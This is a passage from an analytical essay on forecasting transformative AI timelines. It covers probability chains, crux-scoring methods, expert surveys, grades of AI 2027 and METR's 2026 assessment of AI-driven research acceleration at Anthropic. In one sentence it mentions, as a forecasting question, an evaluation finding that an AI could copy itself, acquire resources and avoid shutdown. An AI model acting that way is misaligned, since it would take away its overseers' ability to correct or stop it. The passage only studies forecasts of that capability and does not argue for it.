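| 95% | 60% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' ten probabilities have the same product as ten steps at 58% each. Ten steps at about 79% each would give 10%, and ten at 93% would give 50%. Small errors in the same direction also compound, so if every estimate is too low by a tenth of its value, the product is too low by a factor of 2.6.

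Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They argue that their chain is still fair because the steps are generic enough to cover different routes to AGI and the probabilities are properly conditional.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of such chains the multiple-stage fallacy. The main example in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* is statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at no more than 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Two more at 50% would have left him with a 25% chance, but his chance on prediction markets was 75%. The original 2% may have been reasonable, since many people were surprised. The likelier mistake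 was to assume that Trump, after passing four stages, would still have only a 50% chance at each of the other two.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to develop, and each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and a 30% chance if it is hard. Before any step has been attempted, each has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. The true probability is 17%, because all ten steps succeed 35% of the time if AGI is easy and almost never if it is hard. Each success is evidence that AGI is easy, so the correct conditional probabilities rise from 60% for the first step to 75%, 84%, 88% and eventually almost 90%.

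A reviewer can test a chain for this mistake by asking the forecaster for two probabilities at each step, one as things look today and one assuming that the earlier steps have happened. If the two are always the same, even for steps with a common cause, the forecaster probably hasn't taken the earlier steps into account. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do take them into account. They would have given chip and power production a substantially lower probability without AGI, and they raised the risks of war and regulation because they expect AGI to alarm governments.

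Reordering the steps is another good test, since the product should stay the same, but their forecast does worse on it. If the first five steps have all happened by 2043, the world already has cheap AGI, robots and enough chips, so wars and pandemics have little left to derail. The last five probabilities should be close to 100%, and the forecast should be about 1.1%. The 0.4% is right only if the first five probabilities already assume that nothing derails progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders mention in a footnote that a different order might make more sense in places, but they didn't work through the alternatives.

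Even people who know the rule find it hard to follow. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) defends a chain of conditional probabilities about cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) that Yudkowsky had called an egregious example of the fallacy. But jefftk agrees that it is really hard to imagine several surprising things having happened and to update as far as one would after seeing them.

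The second fault is to treat a step as necessary when there are ways around it. In the forum discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a commenter compared the forecast to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring all five to be above average, which gives 3% instead of 50%. In AI development too, very efficient algorithms can make up for expensive chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that the comparison doesn't apply because they multiplied conditional probabilities, but conditioning doesn't help if a step isn't necessary. Their better defence, which the commenter partly accepted, is that the running-cost step already combines software and hardware, so a surplus in one can offset a shortfall in the other.

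A forecaster can test whether a step is necessary by asking how likely the outcome would be if that step failed. For a necessary step, the probability is zero. Fast learning doesn't pass, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' side of the discussion accepts that learning at a human pace would be no obstacle if AGI existed today. It would become an obstacle if AGI arrived in, say, 2038 and had only a few years left to learn nearly every human job. If there is a 30% chance that AGI arrives early enough to learn at a human pace, the step's probability rises from 40% to 58%, and the final forecast rises from 0.4% to 0.6%.

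The commenter's most important alternative route bypasses several steps at once. AI might first automate AI research, and the resulting AI could then work on robots and cheaper computation. The AI Futures Model includes the same feedback loop. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agree that this loop could speed up progress enormously, but they expect slow and costly real-world feedback to hold AI back, as it has with self-driving cars.

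The last fault is that people avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so a forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps. Someone who gives a step 60% and then splits it in two should give each half about 77%. If they give each half 60% instead, the probability of the whole step falls to 36%. An early version of jefftk's cryonics estimate had so many categories for "other" problems that these alone added up to a 75% chance of failure.

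Merging steps and asking forecasters again will usually show whether the number of steps has lowered the result. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' numbers combine into 24% for the software, 4.4% for running costs, robots and chips together, and 38% for avoiding every derailment. If other forecasters gave much higher probabilities for those three questions, the number of steps would be part of the reason for the low result. Listing many routes to an outcome can have the opposite effect and make it look likely. Ten independent routes to AGI with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one works.

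Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that nobody should use the method at all, though jefftk's best counterexample doesn't help much with AGI. Businesses successfully estimate what share of visitors will buy something by multiplying the rates at which people move from one stage to the next, but they can measure those rates on thousands of visitors, while each step towards AGI happens only once. For AGI, the chain is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for calculating a probability. Someone who accepts the judges' 10% can go down the table and see which of the ten numbers they would have to change.

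### Scoring a question by how much its answer would change a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute looks for single questions whose answers would change a forecast a lot. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) spent about an hour interviewing each of 21 experts and three superforecasters on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The method would work equally well for forecasting the date of an AI milestone.

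A conditional tree is a diagram that connects an outcome to earlier events and shows how much each event would raise or lower the outcome's probability. Interviewees first gave their probability of extinction. They then named an event that would raise that probability a lot and was at least 10% likely by some early date, and repeated this for two later dates. The interviewers sometimes asked people who were already very worried for events that would lower it. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. For each one, eight superforecasters estimated how likely the event was, and how likely extinction would be with and without it.

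The score for a question is its value of information. If U is the outcome and c is the event, then

value of information = P(c) × D(P(U if c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U if not c), P(U))

D measures how far a new probability q is from an old one p:

D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The researchers divide this by the score for learning U itself to get the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. This share is much like the first-order index, but it uses uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome instead of variance.

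*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives an example that shows how hard it is for a question to score well. Someone who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25% considers an event that is 20% likely. If it happens, their estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it rises to 29.7%. The two values of D are 0.123 and 0.006, and their weighted average is 0.029. Learning whether the catastrophe occurs would score 0.562, so the question scores about 5% of that. The score is low because the large drop is unlikely and the more likely answer barely changes the forecast.

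McCaslin and colleagues found that, among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the full comparison scored higher than all ten platform questions. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding ineffectively, scored 6.3%. The best platform question, about whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%.

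Many of the platform questions were therefore almost useless for this purpose, though their writers hadn't designed them for it. The comparison also relies on eight people, all relatively sceptical of AI risk, who made some of their estimates very quickly. The scores measure how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody knows yet whether they will, since the earliest of these questions resolve in 2030.

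### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues used the same kind of score to study a disagreement. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, with the median sceptic putting in 80 hours and the median worried participant putting in 31. They also looked for cruxes, mostly questions that would resolve by 2030.

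The worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even the small fall in the worried group wasn't mainly due to the sceptics' arguments. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three gave the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release as the reason. Follow-up surveys showed that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which makes misunderstanding an unlikely explanation. (Steelmanning relies on the same skill and is another way of finding cruxes.)

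To find questions that would bring the groups together, the researchers calculated each question's value of discrimination, which is the disagreement between two people now minus the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer. The best question was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A typical pair should expect the answer to reduce their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

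That seems small, but the formula makes a high score difficult. Two people can only expect the answer to a question to bring them closer if they disagree about how likely the event it asks about is. Suppose a worried person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and a sceptic at 1%. The worried person thinks a dangerous capability has a 60% chance of appearing by 2030, and would change their estimate of catastrophe to 35% if it did and 10% if it didn't. The sceptic gives the capability a 10% chance, and would change their estimate to 5.5% or 0.5%. If the researchers use a compromise probability of 29% for the capability, the expected gap falls from 24 points to about 15. The narrowing comes from the case where the capability doesn't appear, which the sceptic expected and the worried person didn't. If both had given the capability the same probability, the score could not have been positive,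 however important they thought the capability was.

For Kokotajlo and Lifland, then, a good crux would be an event in the next few months to which they give clearly different probabilities. One candidate is coding uplift, which Kokotajlo's medians in the three-input model imply will reach 5x by June 2027. If Lifland gave that a much lower probability, they would learn something from the result well before either expects an AC.

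The worried participants and the sceptics also disagreed about timelines. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would be better than humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Most of the 405-year gap must therefore come from what they expect to happen after AI reaches that level.

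Questions about near-term AI capabilities and economic effects were mostly weak cruxes, and the questions that would most affect one group's views were usually different from those that would most affect the other's. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that any shared list of questions is limited because people who disagree often divide the problem up differently. One remedy is to put your own probabilities into the other person's breakdown and see which results you find hard to believe.

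### Would automated research triple the pace of progress?

In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, on a question much closer to timelines. The two organizations asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would speed up more than threefold if AI matched top human researchers on AI research tasks by 2027.

The survey used effective compute as its measure of progress. Forecasters estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, matching that growth would require a millionfold increase in two years. Forecasters then estimated this chance again, assuming various results on tests of AI's research ability.

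| Median probability of a threefold speed-up | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition reduces the gap from 12 points to 2.5, and METR concludes that it would resolve most of the disagreement on this question. But nearly all of the change comes from the superforecasters. Taken at face value, the experts' medians mean that they would hardly change their forecast if AI started doing a month of research on its own. That would be strange for people who expect automated research to speed up progress, unless they already thought such an AI almost certain. But the medians come from separate sets of answers, and no single expert necessarily gave both.

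Other results were less useful as cruxes. Neither group would learn much from AI beating humans on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, because many already expected that by 2027. One participant thought the benchmark missed the novelty and open-ended planning that research needs. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters would think a threefold speed-up more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

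The groups disagreed most about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within a year. For every event, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold speed-up, but the gap remained. To some extent the groups were answering different questions, because experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were split on whether it would mean that. Experts also expected AGI to change energy use massively, whereas superforecasters thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent such rapid changes.

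With eight experts, the median is the average of the fourth and fifth answers, so one changed answer can move it noticeably. Some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the mean is unstable too. The experts also weren't typical of the field. Five of the eight had a relevant advanced degree or experience in machine learning research, and the others qualified through forecasting. METR calls the results only suggestive. The survey is most useful for its design, because the faster progress METR found at Anthropic in 2026 has made the question much less hypothetical.

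### Newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up LEAP, a larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers to a two-part question about AGI, given in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

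Reporting 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI would leave out the 20% chance that there is no such agreement this century. Someone who gave the experts' median answers would reach an overall chance of 50% in about 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%.

The question is also about what panelists will think rather than whether AGI exists. After readers objected in comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected an earlier report that had presented a forecast of panelists' opinions as an ordinary probability.

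Another survey let people record in advance how their forecasts would change with evidence from Active Site's randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together once participants had seen the trial's results and each other's answers. The 2023 groups' forecasts had converged far less after eight weeks of argument. Since participants in the trial survey saw the results and the answers at the same time, it isn't clear how much of the convergence came from the evidence and how much from conformity.

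Policymakers need forecasts that are conditional on choices they could make. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. A crux only has to be evidence about the outcome, not a cause of it, so a question about one can be very informative without helping a government decide what to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that LEAP has begun to ask about risks under specific scenarios for AI progress, but those scenarios still describe what AI can do rather than what a government might choose.

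All these methods depend on people judging the near future well, because a crux's score includes the probability that the event happens. LEAP's experts have often been too cautious in these judgments. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on a hard programming benchmark was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. If a panel wrongly considers an event unlikely, it can get a low score as a crux, and the researchers may then drop the question that would have changed people's minds first.

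## Comparing forecasts with what happened

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months and publishes its reasons, so readers can see how each piece of news changed the forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder (AC) from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030.

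### A year and a half from two inputs

Kokotajlo mainly changed two inputs. He lowered his estimate of the current doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and he lowered the 80% time horizon needed for AC from three years of human work to one.

A plain exponential shows roughly how much each change matters. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's 27 minutes to three working years takes 13.7 doublings, or 75 months at the old rate and 55 at the new one. Lowering the required horizon from three working years to one removes another six months. On this calculation, the shorter doubling time accounts for about three-quarters of the shift, or two-thirds if the required horizon is changed first. Kokotajlo's median moved by only about 18 months, probably because his curve is superexponential and the later doublings were already short. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount. His doubling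 time fell to 4.5 months, and the update mentions no change to his required horizon, which also suggests that the doubling time accounted for most of the shift.

The evidence for the two changes is quite different. METR had re-estimated its time horizons with a larger set of tasks, and the new trend was faster than the old one. Newly tested models, including Opus 4.6, also stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. So the revision came partly from better measurement of past progress and partly from new models. Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon because Opus 4.6 impressed him. His impression is evidence about the requirement only if Opus 4.6 was more useful than one would expect from its measured horizon.

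Other forecasters underestimated progress in the same months. On 14 January, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, so one more doubling in the remaining ten months would reach her median. Cotra called her forecast much too conservative, though METR's estimate was very noisy.

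### Grading AI 2027

A scenario with dated predictions allows a broader comparison. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares how fast each quantity in the AI 2027 scenario moved with how fast the scenario predicted it would. A score of 1x means the quantity moved as fast as predicted, and 0.5x means it moved half as fast.

| Quantity | AI 2027 | What happened |
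|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, against a central run of the 2025 model | 1x | 1.04x |
| 80% time horizon, against the graph on the website | 1x | 0.66x |

Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%. Their averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%. Across individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%, but they considered these worse indicators. By July 2026, a preliminary analysis with more data had raised the overall figure to about 75%.

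The two time-horizon rows use the same measurements. They differ because the website's graph contained the error described earlier, so the grade depends on which curve counts as the prediction.

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an earlier outside assessment from autumn 2025, was more favorable. It put progress about one month behind the scenario, since nearly everything predicted for August had happened by the end of September. But AI 2027 came out in April 2025, so five months of predictions had taken six months, a pace of 83%. At that pace, the delay would grow to more than half a year by the end of 2027.

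AI 2027 places takeoff in 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in compute and research staff, which gave mid-2028 to mid-2030. Without that allowance, the same calculation at 75% of the scenario's pace gives August 2027 to December 2028.

All of these dates assume that one overall percentage is a good guide to when takeoff begins. A post on the blog Second Thoughts disputed this, because the speed-up that AI gives to research was at only 17% of its predicted level. On this view, the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data centres, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in practice. One of the graders replied that revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded it. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but takeoff in the scenario begins when AI speeds up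 AI research. AI 2027 had done badly on that speed-up, partly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

Nine months later it was the quantity on which reality had pulled ahead.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of headcount and training compute, staff surveys, figures on how much code people merged, and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November.

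The main public result uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points before and after October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so in one year the company had made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the earlier rate.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so AI's share must have grown during 2026. Staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting researchers and was not yet doing much research on its own.

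The size of the acceleration depends on which models the calculation includes and what kind of line it fits:

| Estimate | Acceleration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5x | Published about six weeks before METR's report |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7x | Without the newest internal models |
| METR | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) | Includes unreleased models |
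| An outside refit | 1.63x | Allows a one-off jump at Mythos |
| METR staff's overall judgment | About 2x (1.3x to 3x) | All the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted |

METR's figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because, as Infobae reports, METR added models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. With public models alone, according to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone could still argue that Mythos had been a single step up and the underlying rate had not changed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones.)

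The internal models rule out a step with no acceleration afterwards, but not a step followed by some acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) is the source of the outside refit. dprkay expected a jump at Mythos followed by moderately faster growth, and found that this matched the points quite well. Some of the points are also less independent than they look. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes this to mean that they are different versions of the same underlying model.

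A confidence interval for the ratio of two slopes accounts for scatter around the lines, but usually not for uncertainty about whether to use two lines that change slope in October 2025. METR's range of 1.3x to 3x, which is based on its own judgment, is wider because it allows for more uncertainty.

METR lists several reasons its 1.9x estimate could be wrong. AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other kinds of work. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate any comparison with it. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the one METR measured, the estimate would fall to about 1.6x. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes understated gains in real use.

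Naam gives some support to the suspicion about a slow baseline, writing in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration was the company catching up with the leaders. But dprkay puts the recent AECI trend at 29 points a year, and dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15. Lifland and colleagues used 15 points a year for the Epoch index in August. If the two scales are comparable, Anthropic's earlier progress was not unusually slow.

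### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Researchers at both organizations were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

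Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and added that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

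Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question METR's independence, because Anthropic decides how much access it gets. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

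METR's findings about Anthropic's risk report suggest that METR was not inclined to please the company. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below twofold and called it plausible that the company had already passed that level. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

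In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, which pointed to low risk, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's conclusion in November was not based mainly on such surveys, but readers cannot see most of what it was based on.

### Keeping only the runs that match

METR estimated how much faster AI progress runs because of AI. It is rare to have a measurement of a quantity that a timelines model had already predicted. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI adds about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues use the 1.7 figure.

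A pace of 1.7x requires much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because labour is only one of the inputs to progress. In the August version of the AI Futures Model, even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November 2026.

Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its inputs and filtered the simulation runs. Each run simulates a whole history, so they could discard those whose pace of progress in November 2026 did not match the observed pace. This removes unsuitable combinations of inputs without anyone having to decide which input was wrong. In the remaining runs, the median date for reaching a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was February 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of SAR before 2029 at 50%.

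They then added a second observation, an AI-driven pace of 1.2x in May 2026, and the forecast date moved later. A pace of 1.2x in May is also a sign of acceleration, but a run that is already at a higher pace in May grows more slowly to reach 1.7x in November. Suppose AI's contribution, the pace minus one, doubles every two months and reaches 0.7 in November. It would have been only 0.09 in May. If it was 0.2 in May, it doubled every 3.3 months instead. After November, the first curve needs four months to reach a pace of 3.8x, and the second needs nearly seven.

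Most of the runs that survived the check against the November figure alone were growing too fast to fit the May figure. One observation fixes the level, but narrowing down the growth rate much requires a second observation.

Filtering is less reliable when the observation is this surprising, because all the surviving runs come from the far end of the original distribution, where the model's assumptions were least likely to have been checked against data. Some of these runs probably reach 1.7x for the wrong reason. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste in September 2026 already equals that of a median human researcher, which is hard to reconcile with what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI was mostly assisting people. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

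Filtering a model's runs to match an observation can't show that the model itself is wrong. When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, as this one did the 1.7x pace, the model is usually the first thing to doubt. Suppose Kokotajlo had thought there was a 20% chance that some rival model was right, and that the rival gave a 1.7x pace a 30% chance. After the observation, the rival would be about 65% likely to be right.

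The observation may also be wrong. Suppose a forecaster's median for the AI-driven pace was 1.2x, with a 4% chance of more than 1.7x, and the forecaster reads METR's range of 1.3x to 3x as an 80% interval. On a logarithmic scale, the forecaster's prior and METR's estimate are about equally precise, so the combined estimate is midway between them, at about 1.4x. Keeping only the runs near 1.7x treats METR's estimate as exact. The right correction is probably smaller than in this example, though, because METR's staff hadn't expected a large acceleration either and had presumably allowed for that before settling on twice the old rate.

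### Simpler routes to the same year

Lifland and colleagues did not rely on the filter alone. They also extended several trends by simpler methods:

| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| Full model, filtered to 1.7x in November | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended at the recent rate of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up for each point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
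| Self-reported labour uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Toy model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |

The second row is the most useful check on the filter because it assumes no further speedup from automation, and it still gives 2027. The filtered model's date is earlier because it includes further automation and its surviving runs start with better research taste. The two dates in the third row come from different assumptions about the past. The December date assumes that Anthropic's self-reports are accurate, while the July date assumes that no meaningful automation existed a year earlier, which makes the recent rise steeper.

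Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence within about a year, but only if AI research can keep accelerating without more compute. The forecasters infer a date for SAR from that prediction.

Nearly all these methods use data from Anthropic, and several use its staff's impressions of their own productivity. If METR's estimate is too high, most of the dates are too early. The staff's impressions are the weakest evidence and give the latest date.

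After weighing the methods, all of the forecasters expected SAR to arrive in 2027. They gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed with the direction of the update but gave SAR a somewhat less than 50% chance of arriving in 2027. He worried that people who had ignored earlier evidence were now overreacting. The companies had been reporting rapid acceleration for months, so in his view most of the update should have come sooner.

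### What the model got wrong

Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation in both the model's inputs and its equations, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading explanations involves coding by AI that is close to the AC level. Their extrapolation from ECI also implies that the pace could have risen as quickly as METR estimates only if each new point of ECI has recently added more to research speed than the point before.

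The AI Futures Model gave later dates than the AI 2027 model partly because, in the new model, AI sped up research less before it could do all of the coding. If METR's estimate is right, the AI-driven pace is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In that case the old scenario came closer to what happened on this point, even though the group had corrected an error in the old code and had better reasons for its new equations.

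That doesn't show that the old model was right. It also predicted that AI would contribute far more in 2025 than it did. A forecast that starts too high and rises too slowly can be nearly right around the time the actual values catch up with it.

### Experiment compute

METR's 80% is the figure that Karthik Tadepalli doubts most. He had written an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but changed his mind within weeks. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute, which researchers use to try out ideas before a full training run.

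He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt to estimate how much this could matter. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its old trend implied, and nothing else changed, progress would run 1.24 times as fast. Dividing 1.9 by 1.24 leaves about 1.5x for everything else, so on a logarithmic scale the extra compute would explain a third of the acceleration. METR's 80% leaves only a fifth of the acceleration for all causes other than AI. With Tadepalli's figure, experiment compute just 50% above trend would account for that entire fifth.

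Tadepalli also gives a reason to expect such an increase. When AI makes researchers more productive, each of them can make good use of more compute, so a company that sees large gains from AI should buy more compute. He concludes that experiment compute probably matters about as much as AI's help. That would require experiment compute to be nearly three times its trend level, and he doesn't show that it is.

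His argument also leaves the cause of the speedup unclear. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then AI indirectly caused that part of the speedup too. But help from AI can grow as fast as AI improves, whereas a company can raise its compute above trend only for as long as it can buy chips and power. The AI Futures Model takes compute growth as given, so counting a burst of compute as help from AI makes the filter keep runs in which AI improves research too quickly.

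METR, which had access to detailed compute figures, offers a partial reply. It saw no sign that experiment compute would hold back progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, side more with Tadepalli. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI.

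### Would Anthropic rather lose 98% of its researchers?

Tadepalli's other objection concerns the staff surveys. He had shown in his explainer that, in Greenblatt's model, AI could speed up progress by about 1.6x with an uplift of only 7x, well below the 12x in Anthropic's informal polls. The 7x figure uses Redwood Research's strict definition, which is seven hours of work in every hour.

He later calculated that if AI makes each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing frontier AI. This fits the common assumption that quadrupling the number of people only doubles output. Under that assumption, making everyone seven times faster is equivalent to having 49 times as many people, so the company could do without 48 of every 49 researchers, or about 98%. He calculates that it should also prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing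 frontier AI.

Applying the same two rules to other uplifts gives:

| Uplift | Researchers worth giving up to keep AI | Experiment compute worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | About 40% | About 30% |
| 2x | 75% | Nearly 60% |
| 7x | 98% | 91% |
| 12x | More than 99% | About 95% |

OpenAI had asked its researchers almost exactly this question. The median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's compute, which corresponds to the first row. In Greenblatt's model, an uplift of 1.3x speeds up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. Tadepalli thinks the true figure is higher, but not by much. He suspects people report large multiples because they think of their best days with AI, and because "12x" is easier to say than "1,100% more productive".

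It is a strong argument against taking 12x literally, but the OpenAI survey has its own problems. Researchers reported what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, so the results leave out whatever GPT-5.2 contributes. That comparison is reasonable for an acceleration that began in October 2025, but it understates AI's total effect. OpenAI's researchers may also gain less from AI than Anthropic's do. Finally, people have little practice at judging how many colleagues they would trade for a better model.

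A third estimate, based on merged code, falls between those from the two surveys. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026) put the eightfold increase into several standard economic models, assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before. All of the models implied that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

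A rough interpolation between Tadepalli's two results suggests that a 2x uplift speeds up progress by about 1.2x, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues used for May. Reaching 1.7x by November would require a very large rise in uplift, and the main direct evidence for such a rise is a poll that METR itself discounts.

Tadepalli also sees evidence at Google DeepMind that AI's help with research does not yet decide which company leads. Many people, including him, had stopped counting DeepMind among the leading companies because they expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's stronger internal models to keep those two ahead. DeepMind then released models that did very well on benchmarks, while its published results on research automation looked closer to OpenAI's than to METR's picture of Anthropic. If AI's help now decided who leads, a company with less of it should have fallen further behind.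 He concedes that DeepMind may still trail on unreleased models.

### From SAR to TED-AI

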